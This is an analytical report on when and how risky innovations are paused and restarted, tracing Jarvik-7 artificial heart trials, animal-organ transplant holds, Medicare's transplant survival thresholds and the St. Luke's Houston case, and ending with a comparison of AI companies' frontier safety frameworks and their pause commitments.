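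Two of the five patients lived for more than a year, compared with 19% of the people who received human hearts in 1968. Jarvik told Congress that three of his five patients had survived for six months, while only 11 of the first 50 heart transplant patients had. Five patients are too few to prove much, but judging by deaths alone, doctors had less reason to stop than transplant surgeons had in 1969. People were alarmed instead by the survivors' condition. Schroeder lived for a time in an apartment near the hospital and visited his home town, but his strokes left him badly disabled. Haydon rarely left intensive care.

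### The regulator, the hospital company and the manufacturer

In 1976 Congress gave the FDA power over new medical devices, and companies have since needed the agency's permission to test risky ones on people. The FDA gave permission for the Jarvik-7 in 1981, naming DeVries as the surgeon and limiting him to seven patients. Officials thought seven was enough to reveal trends without exposing too many people to harm. The heart transplant teams of 1968 had no such limit. But when officials described the arrangement to Congress, they mentioned no number of deaths or strokes that would end the series early.

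DeVries came close to naming a condition for stopping. After Schroeder's first stroke, he said that if the third, fourth and fifth patients had strokes too, the question would be whether anyone should do the operation at all. George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, quoted this remark at the hearing. Haydon, the third patient, had his stroke about five months after surgery. By then DeVries had already operated on Burcham, without waiting to see how Haydon would do.

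He also had the backing of Humana, a for-profit hospital company based in Louisville. It offered him a post and, according to EBSCO, promised to pay for his first 100 implants, although the FDA had authorised only seven. Humana had good reason to present its patients' progress favourably. On 24 April 1985 the director of its heart institute said that none of the three men then in its care had an irreversible or immediately life-threatening complication, but one of them, Burcham, died within hours.

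Symbion's position was more mixed, because its commercial interest in the device's future could be a reason for restraint as well as haste. Jarvik told Congress that the company was losing about $500,000 on each patient and that a small business could not survive if the government moved too slowly. A federal working group had estimated that 17,000 to 35,000 Americans a year might be candidates, at about $150,000 each. But Symbion also depended on the FDA's goodwill. In May 1986 Jarvik wrote that other surgeons wanted to do permanent implants, but that the company would not apply on their behalf for the time being because doing so might damage relations with the agency.

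Commercial confidentiality made the results harder to judge. The law barred the FDA from publishing the data Symbion sent it, and DeVries had not yet published his Louisville cases in a medical journal, so doctors who wanted to judge the Jarvik-7 had to rely largely on newspapers and television. Kshitij Mohan, a senior FDA official, told the committee that the agency itself had learned of some of the strokes from the popular press. Starzl, by contrast, had reported all his early failures with liver transplants to other surgeons.

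### The December 1985 panel

By the summer of 1985 the FDA was worried enough to ask Symbion for a detailed report on every patient, and it called a special meeting of its advisory panel for 20 December. In the Los Angeles Times' *FDA to Rethink Its Approval of Jarvik-7 Heart*, one official, Abhi Acharya, said the panel could let DeVries complete his remaining implants or decide that there was "need for a pause, for a re-evaluation of the whole thing".

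The panel was better equipped for this than any group that had reviewed heart or liver transplants in the 1960s. The FDA added specialists in blood, immunity, the nervous system and artificial materials, and excluded anyone with a financial interest in the device. Members heard critics in public, then questioned Jarvik and DeVries in private about confidential patient records. They had to decide whether the complications came from the device or from how doctors had managed the patients. They concluded that the strokes came from both, and that closer monitoring and a different combination of drugs might help.

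The panel voted unanimously to let the work continue under new conditions. DeVries had to revise his treatment plan and bring in more specialists. The FDA would approve each of the three remaining implants separately, after examining the data from the one before. Jarvik complained that this meant no more than one patient every three months. The agency accepted the revised plan on 18 April 1986.

Critics thought this too lenient. Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote in March 1986 that most experts wanted a moratorium on permanent use until someone had solved the clotting problem. Annas wanted all implants to stop until a joint committee of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, with mostly members who were neither doctors nor scientists, had approved rules on patient selection and consent. Both men specified what would have to happen before surgeons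 resumed, which hardly anyone had done for heart transplants in 1970.

DeVries had permission to continue, but he never did another permanent implant. By January 1987 he had gone 20 months without one, and the Los Angeles Times' *Infections Limit Use of Jarvik Heart, Study Finds* reports that he was still looking for his next patient in 1988. The FDA's conditions may have slowed him, but he had stopped operating eight months before the panel met, and he did not start again after the agency approved his plan. Professional opinion had turned against the device. Bjarne Semb, who had operated on Stenberg, announced that he would do no more implants because the device was too crude. Norman Shumway, who had ignored similar advice about heart transplants, said of the artificial heart that "the technology just is not there". A pause took place even though the panel had declined to order one. In January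 1990 the FDA withdrew its permission for the Jarvik-7 because of faults in how Symbion made the device and monitored its use.

### From permanent hearts to temporary ones

Surgeons had meanwhile begun using the same machine to keep patients alive until a transplant. In August 1985 Jack Copeland implanted a Jarvik-7 in Michael Drummond, a 25-year-old who was likely to die before a donor heart became available. Drummond had a very small stroke on the seventh day, received a human heart on the ninth and later went home. Copeland reasoned that anyone who kept the device long enough would suffer some devastating complication, and that surgeons should therefore use it for a week or two at most.

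The Jarvik-7 had much better results as a temporary "bridge" to transplantation than as a permanent implant. By May 1986, surgeons had used it as a bridge in 12 patients, and ten were alive, according to Jarvik. These patients were mostly younger than the permanent recipients, and doctors had followed some of them for only a few weeks, so the device accounts for only part of their better results. Lemelson-MIT's *Robert Jarvik* reports about 70 bridge implants by the end of the 1980s. Infections remained a serious problem, and in 1988 doctors familiar with the device called for a 30-day limit on its use.

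The FDA found this use hard to control because each request concerned a particular person who was about to die. Its draft guidelines allowed surgeons to use an unapproved device once in an emergency, after which the manufacturer had to apply for a proper trial. In December 1985, a surgeon in Minneapolis used Symbion's smaller version of the Jarvik-7 under this rule to keep Mary Lund alive. Copeland then asked to use it for another patient, and the FDA agreed. By the spring of 1986, three people had received the small heart without an approved trial, and the agency explained that its rule was "not absolute".

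Bridging mostly avoided the pause in permanent implants. The same company supplied the same device to many more patients than before, although no one had solved the problem of strokes that had caused the alarm. Liver surgeons had done something similar in 1965, when they stopped replacing livers but began adding extra ones. Unlike the extra livers, bridging worked, and it gave doctors experience with the device in patients who did not have to depend on it for life. In 2004 the FDA approved a descendant of the Jarvik-7 for bridging. Approval for permanent use was harder to get. Healio's *FDA panel* (2005) describes a hearing on a later device, the AbioCor, where speeches by patients' families moved the panel. Members still voted 7–6 against recommending it, and several thought 14 patients were far too few to judge by. The FDA approved it for limited use the following year.

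Strokes aside, Annas argued that bridging a patient to transplant with a machine could not save an extra life, because the supply of donor hearts limited the number of transplants. It only changed who received the next heart. Jarvik replied that doctors did not automatically give his patients priority, and that in at least one case a suitable heart had gone to someone who needed it more urgently. This shows that the surgeons tried to be fair, but it does not answer Annas's objection. If every usable heart already went to a patient, each successful bridge meant that another person on the waiting list did not get a heart, and that person had not agreed to the experiment.

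Jarvik told Congress that "a risk is acceptable when the person at risk understands and accepts it." Annas doubted that dying patients could meet even this standard, since DeVries had said that they did not care whether they read the 17-page consent form. The rule at least made sense for strokes, which harmed only the recipient, but it was little help with animal organs, which could also endanger other people.

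### Viruses from animal donors

Surgeons turned to animals because there were never enough human donors. In 1992 and 1993 Starzl gave baboon livers to two men whose livers had been destroyed by hepatitis B, a virus that baboon livers appeared to resist. *Liver Xenotransplantation* (Nastase, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the patients lived for 70 and 26 days. The first man's new liver showed little sign of rejection when he died, but he had a fungal infection that had spread to his brain.

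These operations also worried infectious disease researchers. Apes and monkeys carry viruses that can adapt to humans fairly easily, and HIV descends from a chimpanzee virus. A transplant puts living animal tissue inside a person for months while drugs suppress the immune system. A virus that adapted to the patient might spread to relatives, hospital staff and eventually strangers. US health agencies issued guidelines that in effect ended transplants from primates, and researchers concentrated on pigs, which have lived alongside people for thousands of years and are easy to breed.

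Pig DNA contains the genes of ancient retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Every pig inherits these genes, so farmers cannot get rid of them by keeping the animals clean. In 1997 virologists in London reported that one of these viruses could infect human cells in the laboratory.

### The 1997 hold and its restart conditions

In October 1997 the FDA put all American trials of living pig tissue on hold. The studies were small, and some involved injecting pig brain cells into people with Parkinson's disease. No patient was known to have caught a pig retrovirus. Before the trials could resume, the FDA required the companies and researchers running them to have sensitive tests for the virus in the pig tissue, a plan for testing and following up the patients, and new consent forms explaining that the virus could infect human cells. Trials began to resume in 1998 as individual sponsors met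 these conditions.

None of the surgical pauses had restart conditions as clear as these. The FDA wrote them down at the start, a laboratory could check them, and the people who wanted to resume did not decide whether they had met them. The pause was also short, so it did patients little harm. But the conditions only required researchers to be able to detect the virus, not to show that it would not spread, and a test for one virus would not reveal another that no one had thought to look for.

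When the immunologist Fritz Bach and his colleagues called for their moratorium in early 1998, they wanted the public to discuss first whether to accept the risk at all. They thought experts could estimate the chance of an epidemic but had no special authority to accept that chance on everyone else's behalf. The FDA did not wait for such a debate. The case for going ahead was that the trials were small and that nobody could learn much about the risk to humans without following some exposed patients. In 1999 researchers reported finding no infections in 160 people who had been in contact with living pig tissue. This was reassuring, but many of the 160 had only had their blood passed briefly through a pig organ outside the body, which is a much weaker test than living with one for years.

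The risk to others also changed what doctors could ask of the patient. Someone who joins an ordinary medical trial can leave at any time. US guidelines from 2001 called for doctors to monitor recipients of animal tissue for life. A patient who later refused the tests would be exercising a normal right but might endanger other people. The guidelines also called for recipients not to donate blood, and applied the same restriction to their close contacts, such as family, who had received no treatment.

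### Gene-edited pigs

Rejection kept whole pig organs out of patients for much longer than the FDA's hold did. Human blood contains antibodies to a sugar on the surface of pig cells, and in experiments on primates such antibodies could destroy an unmodified pig organ within minutes or hours. Breeders have since used gene editing to remove this sugar and two others that provoke the immune system, and have added human genes that help protect the organ.

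David Bennett, a 57-year-old man in Maryland, received the first gene-edited pig heart in January 2022, after hospitals turned him down for a human one. The FDA allowed the operation as an emergency. Bennett lived for two months. His doctors then found that the heart had carried a pig cytomegalovirus, which screening of the donor animal had missed. The virus may have contributed to his death, but there was no sign that it had spread to anyone else, and it was not one of the retroviruses that had worried the FDA in 1997. A second man received a pig heart in 2023 and lived for about six weeks.

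Pig kidneys have lasted longer. Towana Looney kept hers for 130 days before surgeons removed it in April 2025. Tim Andrews, who received his in January 2025, kept it for 271 days. In 2025, the FDA cleared two companies, United Therapeutics and eGenesis, to run formal kidney trials. The United Therapeutics trial was designed to start with six patients and expand to as many as 50.

Pig liver transplants are at an earlier stage. Nastase and colleagues found three published studies by the spring of 2026. In one, surgeons placed a pig liver in a brain-dead person, and in another, doctors circulated blood through a pig liver outside the body. In the third, a living patient received a pig liver alongside his own and survived for 171 days. Surgeons had to remove it after 38 days because clots were forming in its small blood vessels, so his survival is little evidence of how long such an organ can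 last. Nastase and colleagues consider this clotting the main biological obstacle and, for now, see pig livers as a bridge to recovery or to a human liver transplant.

Of the two kidney companies, eGenesis has used gene editing to disable the retroviruses in its pigs, while United Therapeutics relies on selecting and screening animals that still carry them. If disabling the viruses proves reliable, it would protect the patient's family and nurses more than any consent form could, because it would reduce a risk that the patient has no right to accept for them. The FDA has not required companies to disable the viruses before running a trial.

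## US transplant programmes since 2007: survival thresholds as formal triggers

Medicare's 1987 rule on heart transplants required hospitals to meet survival rates for approval but not to maintain them afterwards. In June 2007 Medicare began setting survival requirements for both initial and continued approval, for hearts and most other organs. For the next 12 years, a transplant programme with too many deaths under a published formula could lose its federal funding, a more exact trigger than any surgeons had worked under in the 1960s.

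### The three-part test

The formula relied on a national registry, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which publishes a report on every programme twice a year. Each report covers transplants done over two and a half years. The registry counts how many patients died, and how many transplanted organs (grafts) failed, within a year of surgery. It then estimates how many deaths and failures would be normal for similar patients and donors. It makes this estimate with a Cox model, a statistical method that estimates how factors such as age and illness change a patient's risk over time. This risk adjustment is meant to avoid penalising hospitals for treating sicker people.

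*Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (CMS, 2007) adopted three thresholds from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ sharing in the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the legal text. A programme failed only if either its deaths or its graft failures crossed all three thresholds. The table applies the thresholds to a programme with 5.5 expected deaths.

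| Measure | Threshold for failing | 10 deaths | 11 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed minus expected deaths | Above 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Observed divided by expected deaths | Above 1.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| One-sided p-value | Below 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.025 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

The p-value is the probability that a programme performing as expected would have at least this many deaths by chance. It can be approximated well with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of fairly rare, independent events. With 5.5 deaths expected, the probability of exactly *k* deaths is e^(−5.5) × 5.5^k ÷ k!. The probabilities for zero to nine deaths add up to 0.946, which leaves 0.054 for ten or more. Adding the probability of exactly ten raises the total to 0.975, which leaves 0.025 for 11 or more.

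A single death could therefore decide whether a programme passed or failed. Among 100 programmes of this size that performed exactly as expected, two or three would fail any given report by chance. The test also missed many bad programmes. A programme whose true death rate was twice the expected rate would average 11 deaths, but it would reach the 11 needed to fail only about 54% of the time.

The other two thresholds mattered most for very small programmes, which could otherwise have failed over a few deaths, and very large ones, which could otherwise have failed over a modest excess. With one death expected and four observed, the p-value is 0.019, but the programme passes because the difference is exactly 3. With 60 graft failures expected and 75 observed, the p-value is about 0.03, but the programme passes because the ratio is only 1.25.

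The OPTN had used the same numbers only to pick out programmes for review by other transplant professionals. Medicare made them the most important factor in deciding whether to keep paying, although a programme that failed did not lose approval automatically. Some commenters objected that the figures were never designed for this. Others pointed out that the data were old, and CMS conceded that they would be between one and a half and three years old, because one-year survival takes a year to observe and the registry needs time to compile it. The agency expected to learn from inspections when a programme had improved since, and it required hospitals to report any significant decline.

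It also rejected a suggestion to count deaths on the waiting list. Patients could be on several hospitals' lists, and many received their regular care elsewhere, so it was hard to say which hospital was responsible. This was reasonable, but it meant that hospitals were judged on deaths after a transplant and not on deaths among patients waiting for one.

### What a failing programme could do

A hospital that failed to meet the survival threshold could submit a plan of correction and try to show that it had fixed the problem. It could also ask Medicare to approve the programme anyway because of "mitigating factors", circumstances that explained or outweighed the poor results. Another option was a systems improvement agreement, usually proposed by Medicare rather than the hospital, which postponed the end of funding while the hospital made agreed changes. A hospital could also leave Medicare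 voluntarily or appeal to a judge, though an appeal did not delay the loss of funding.

Medicare gradually softened the test. Guidance issued in 2016 separated serious failures from lesser ones, which generally did not put funding at risk, according to the American Society of Transplantation's *CMS Issues Memo on Revised Guidelines for Solid Organ Transplant Program Outcomes*. From January 2017, CMS also checked whether a failing programme's newer results were improving.

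A hospital could make its programme inactive at any point, which meant turning down all donor organs. ProPublica's *Patients Wait in Limbo* (2018) explains that a pause of up to 14 days carried few obligations. After that, the hospital had to write to everyone on its waiting list, help those who wanted to transfer, and meet extra requirements before it could restart, which sometimes took months. These rules protected patients from being stranded but also gave hospitals a reason to keep a pause under two weeks.

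### Two weeks at Baylor St. Luke's

Denton Cooley did some of the first heart transplants at what is now Baylor St. Luke's Medical Center in Houston. Surgeons there have since done more than 1,400. Of the 21 patients who received hearts there in 2015, six died. In January 2018 Medicare cited the programme because twice as many patients as expected had died within a year of transplants done between January 2014 and June 2016.

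The hospital replied that it had already fixed the problems, and by its own figures 94% of patients treated in 2016 and 2017 had survived a year. But some of its doctors had lost confidence. In May 2018 ProPublica and the Houston Chronicle reported that two senior cardiologists, Roberta Bogaev and Deborah Meyers, had pressed administrators for an external review without success. Both had begun sending some patients to other hospitals. Only a few cardiologists referred patients elsewhere, and the programme continued.

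By 18 May 2018, three of the nine people who had received hearts at St. Luke's that year had died. On 1 June the hospital suspended the programme for 14 days. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted Doug Lawson, a senior executive of the company that owned the hospital, as saying the recent results "deserve an in-depth review before we move forward".

These three deaths would not have crossed Medicare's thresholds. At the national death rate of about 9%, 0.8 deaths would be expected among nine patients, so the excess was only 2.2. The registry also would not have published their one-year results before 2019. The hospital stopped because people recognised a problem at the time, under pressure from the press. Medicare was then still dealing with deaths from three years earlier.

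The programme reopened on 15 June. ProPublica's *St. Luke's Houston Reopens Heart Transplant Program After Two-Week Review* lists the changes. A lung transplant surgeon who had done more than 20 heart transplants would take part in every heart operation. The hospital had tightened its criteria for accepting patients and was recruiting two more surgeons. It said its internal review "did not identify systemic issues related to the quality of the program".

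A week later Medicare announced that it would stop paying for heart transplants at St. Luke's. ProPublica's *Medicare to Terminate Funding for St. Luke's Heart Transplant Program in Houston* quotes the agency's reasons. The hospital had told Medicare that the earlier deaths had three root causes, including what happened during surgery. It knew of these problems in 2016 and was still identifying a need to improve its surgical methods in 2018. Medicare could not confirm from the hospital's documents that the hospital had made the improvements it described, and found no evidence that anyone was checking whether they lasted. St. Luke's said it believed it was eligible for a systems improvement agreement, but Medicare had not offered one.

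Medicare was ruling on the hospital's response to the older deaths, not on the two-week pause, but its reasons also explain why the restart was unconvincing. The hospital reviewed itself, after its own cardiologists had asked for outsiders. The review focused on two recent deaths, although the programme's problems went back to 2015. It was hard to believe that there were no systemic issues when the hospital was reorganising the surgical team and had told Medicare about root causes. Several important posts were still vacant, and a committee of the hospital's board expected to keep studying improvements into the following year. Nobody had said on 1 June what the review would have to find before transplants resumed.

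The length of the pause also invited suspicion, because it was the longest the hospital could take without triggering the extra requirements. Alexander Aussi, a consultant who helps transplant programmes meet regulations, had predicted a much longer pause. He had once helped run a Californian heart programme that suspended operations for more than three years. St. Luke's did have reason to resume quickly, since it had 89 people on its waiting list, about six of them in urgent need. But two other hospitals within walking distance also transplanted hearts, so a longer pause would have harmed patients less than in most cities, provided they knew about it. One couple on the list learned of the suspension from a reporter.

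CMS (2018) set out its final decision in a letter dated 16 July, and funding ended on 17 August, more than three years after the worst run of deaths. The hospital's other transplant programmes kept their approval. In October St. Luke's replaced the heart programme's surgical director and appointed a senior executive to oversee compliance. Aussi welcomed both changes in ProPublica's *St. Luke's in Houston Replaces Heart Transplant Surgical Director*. The hospital dropped its appeal about eight months after the funding ended. This time someone outside the hospital decided whether the heart programme was ready, and it regained approval in September 2020 after an inspection, according to St. Luke's Health's *Baylor St. Luke's Medical Center's Heart Transplant Program Back in Compliance* (2020).

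### Did the thresholds make hospitals too cautious?

When Medicare proposed the thresholds in 2005, commenters warned that hospitals would protect their survival rates by refusing high-risk patients and imperfect organs. They also feared that Medicare would punish hospitals for taking part in research that turned out badly. The agency replied that the registry could adjust for such risks and kept the thresholds.

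St. Luke's did become more cautious. After the deaths of 2015 it removed some higher-risk patients from its waiting list and became choosier than other hospitals about donor hearts. It did 14 heart transplants in the first half of that year and six in the second. The pace slowed sharply again from January 2018, the month of Medicare's citation. This fits the warning but does not prove that the thresholds caused the change. Stanford's surgeons also chose healthier patients after 1970, because the sickest could not benefit, though they had no threshold to meet. A hospital's survival rate can rise because it selects patients well or because it turns away people it could have helped, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

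Another hospital did the opposite and expanded its heart transplant programme after new surgical leaders took over. *Evaluation of Case Volumes of a Heart Transplant Program and Short-term Outcomes* reports that the number of transplants rose by 374%, while the changes at four other centres in the region ranged from a 10% fall to a 68% rise. The surgeons accepted hearts that more hospitals had turned down, from older and less healthy donors, and operated on sicker patients. Short-term results stayed about the same. The study compared one hospital before and after the new leaders arrived, without adjusting for risk, and the national system for allocating hearts changed at the same time. Still, it suggests that hospitals were refusing some usable hearts.

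Fear of Medicare was one possible reason among others. In 2005, before the thresholds took effect, Medicare investigated and cited a hospital whose liver programme was accused of turning down large numbers of organs, and the hospital closed the programme.

The OPTN later searched five years of research for direct evidence that fear of review made hospitals avoid risk. It found nine relevant articles but no definitive proof (Shepherd, 2024, *Update Criteria for Post-Transplant Graft Survival Metrics*). Some articles reported that people in the field believed hospitals were avoiding risk for this reason. Others, using a survey of transplant professionals and data on how many patients programmes treated and how ill they were, did not support that belief.

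Two of the studies came closer to testing whether fear of review was holding hospitals back, because they examined rule changes. In one, the OPTN had stopped counting transplants of high-risk kidneys into recipients with poor long-term prospects in its reviews. If hospitals had been avoiding these kidneys for fear of review, they should have begun accepting more of them. The other study examined an improvement project whose participants had different arrangements for OPTN review. Neither change seemed to have much effect on how often hospitals accepted kidneys, how many kidneys donors yielded or how many patients died waiting.

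This is evidence against a large effect but does not rule one out. The OPTN could exempt transplants only from its own reviews, and both studies appeared in 2020, so they probably cover years when Medicare's test still applied and gave hospitals a separate reason for caution. The search also missed any research from before about 2019, when most of the argument over Medicare's test took place. On this evidence, the thresholds gave hospitals a reason to avoid risk, and many professionals thought hospitals acted on it, but it is not clear how many fewer transplants took place as a result.

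The benefits are just as hard to measure. *Associations Among Different Domains of Quality Among US Liver Transplant Programs* reports that one-year survival after liver transplants rose from about 82% in 1992 to 92% in 2020, while the registry and its predecessor published every programme's results. Better drugs and surgical experience must explain some of the rise. By 2020, 95% of programmes were within 7% of the average, so a survival threshold could do little to separate good programmes from mediocre ones.

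### Why Medicare dropped the test in 2019

On 30 September 2019, about a year after it stopped funding heart transplants at St. Luke's, Medicare abolished the outcome test and the minimum number of transplants for programmes it had already approved (Federal Register, 2019). Officials had concluded that the test discouraged hospitals from using available organs. They expected its removal to lead to more transplants, fewer discarded organs and less paperwork for hospitals. The change also fitted a government plan to make kidney transplants easier to get.

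Most commenters supported the change, including the OPTN and major organisations of transplant surgeons. Surgeons had an interest in weaker oversight, but patient groups supported the change too. Opponents asked how Medicare would find dangerous programmes. Medicare answered that the registry would still publish results every six months, inspectors would check whether hospitals investigated their own failures, and complaints could prompt an investigation. Some commenters wanted better measures instead, such as long-term survival or deaths on the waiting list, but Medicare decided that re-approval should no longer depend on specific outcome measures.

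New programmes still had to pass the three-part test. Medicare was therefore back to something like its 1987 arrangement, except that anyone could now look up a programme's results.

The case for change was strong in one respect, because a test that counted deaths after surgery but ignored deaths on the waiting list was bound to reward caution. But Medicare could have used the thresholds to decide which hospitals to inspect, as some commenters had suggested in 2005, and not which to fund, and it later did much the same.

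### Oversight in 2026

Under CMS's *Prioritizing Transplant Program Reapproval Surveys Based on Performance* (2025), Medicare began using outcome data again in October 2025 to choose which programmes to inspect first. It combines four measures into one score: patient survival, graft survival, how often a hospital accepts the organs it is offered, and how quickly its patients receive transplants. The pilot covers adult kidney programmes, and officials expected to select about 20 in the first year. A poor score leads to an earlier inspection but does not by itself put funding at risk. Every programme must still be inspected at least every five years.

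In July 2025 Medicare also began a six-year payment scheme, compulsory for certain kidney transplant hospitals, that aims to increase transplants and includes a measure of graft survival, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025). CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026) revised the scheme from July 2026.

The OPTN still uses numerical triggers, but now has four. Two concern graft survival, one in the first 90 days and the other over the rest of the first year. The others cover deaths before transplant and how often a programme accepts organs, so a hospital can no longer improve its standing simply by refusing difficult cases. *Spring 2025 MPSC Metrics Overview* (Schnellinger and Shepherd, 2025) reports that the OPTN flagged 63 of 731 active programmes that spring. It flagged 18 for graft survival, 25 for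 accepting too few organs and 21 for deaths before transplant, with one programme flagged twice.

When a programme is flagged, the OPTN first sends it questions. The OPTN can then hold an informal discussion, send other transplant professionals to visit or, very rarely, ask the programme to become inactive. Shepherd reports that 11 of 47 programmes questioned about graft survival in July 2022 were still under review in November 2023.

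An OPTN task force trying to increase transplants asked the network's standards committee to consider a moratorium on reviewing graft survival. The committee refused, citing patient safety, but agreed to loosen the threshold for adults. The OPTN had flagged a programme if there was at least a 50% chance that its true rate of graft failure was more than 1.75 times the expected rate. In November 2024 its board raised the multiple to 2.25. On data from January 2024, the change would have cut flags from 42 to 14 and missed four of the 11 programmes that remained under review the longest. St. Luke's had about twice the expected number of deaths when Medicare cited it, so a programme with similar results might not be flagged today, although the measures are not quite the same.

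Committee members accepted this risk partly because they had found the vast majority of programmes with serious safety problems through means other than graft survival, such as patient safety reports.

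## What AI companies have promised about pausing

Medicare applied its survival thresholds only after patients had died. AI companies have mostly promised to act sooner, when tests suggest that a model could cause great harm. They make these promises in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that each company writes, publishes and can change. The frameworks link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and sometimes to a pause.

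Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the next year, other developers agreed to publish their own. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published frameworks and six that had promised to but had not.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

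Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more dangerous models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up with them. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

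Anthropic loosened some of the details in October 2024. It stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required an overall argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also reviewed its own compliance and reported several small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. In response, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work. The delay hardly mattered, but the extension shows how easily a company can move deadlines it sets for itself.

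Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the main promise, describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By then the promise had an exception, which Stelling and colleagues point out. If another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own models would add little to the risk.

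Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also told Business Insider it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

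Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to delaying development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning either one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI that has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities.

In the first situation, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own measures are at least as good.

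Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, the case Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic also does not promise a delay for a model that could help someone make biological weapons, although it does promise safeguards. The first promise also allows a pause to end for a reason unrelated to safety. A surgeon following the same rule could resume a dangerous operation because another hospital was about to start performing it.

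### How four companies' promises compare

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, and Meta's Frontier AI Framework starts from catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent. The table gives Anthropic's terms as of December 2026. For the other three companies, it follows Stelling and colleagues' 2025 assessment of the frameworks.

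| | Anthropic (2026) | OpenAI (2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a pause | A "highly capable" model, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors have strong safeguards | A capability at the Critical level | No firm trigger, though Critical Capability Levels call for safeguards | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, if safeguards fail |
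| What the pause covers | Development and release | Development, but not withdrawal of a released model | No firm commitment on either | Development, with access limited to a few experts |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and an oversight trust | Company leaders, advised by a safety group; a board committee can overrule them | Governance bodies that the company does not name | A leadership team |
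| What permits restarting | A strong argument that risk is contained, safeguards that match competitors', or loss of the lead | Adequate safeguards, with no stated standard for security at the Critical level | No stated test for ending a pause | Safeguards that reduce risk to "moderate levels", which Meta does not define |
| Whether competitors' behaviour can release the company | Yes | Partly, because it can judge its safeguards against theirs | Partly, because it can justify a release by how little risk it adds to theirs | Partly, because the trigger does not apply if another system already enables the scenario |

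Of the four, OpenAI has the plainest promise, to "halt further development" at the Critical level. It first had to apply that level in 2026, when *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that its Astra model had reached Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI described stronger safeguards for releasing the model. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the framework. A company is poorly placed to revise a rule impartially when one of its own products has just triggered it.

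Google DeepMind made its framework vaguer between versions 2 and 3. Version 2 defined one threshold for automated AI research partly as doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, which version 3 changed to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils that would review decisions with an "appropriate governance function". Under version 3, it can also compare its risks with competitors' when deciding on a release. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they note that a company can simplify a public document while improving what it does internally.

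All four companies therefore tie their standards to one another's in some way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others used weaker safeguards. But if every company measures itself against the rest, one that lowers its standards makes it easier for the others to do the same. Meta's trigger is the clearest example, because once a competitor releases a model that makes a catastrophic scenario possible, Meta's model is no longer unique in doing so, even though the danger has grown.

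### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy angered people who had taken the earlier version as a firm promise. In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from any AI company were worthless. In a second post, thezvi argues that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

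Part of the dispute is about what Anthropic had led people to believe. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself "to the mast" and would pause on its own, and that the company was responsible for this. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times. By his account, they presented the policy, rather than any vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities, as the explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

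Anthropic's defenders can point to the Risk Reports it now publishes every three to six months, which explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The Trust can also demand an outside review. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

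Anthropic has since used that freedom, at least to delay a release. On 30 November it postponed its next model by six weeks to work on protections, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors do not always punish a short delay.

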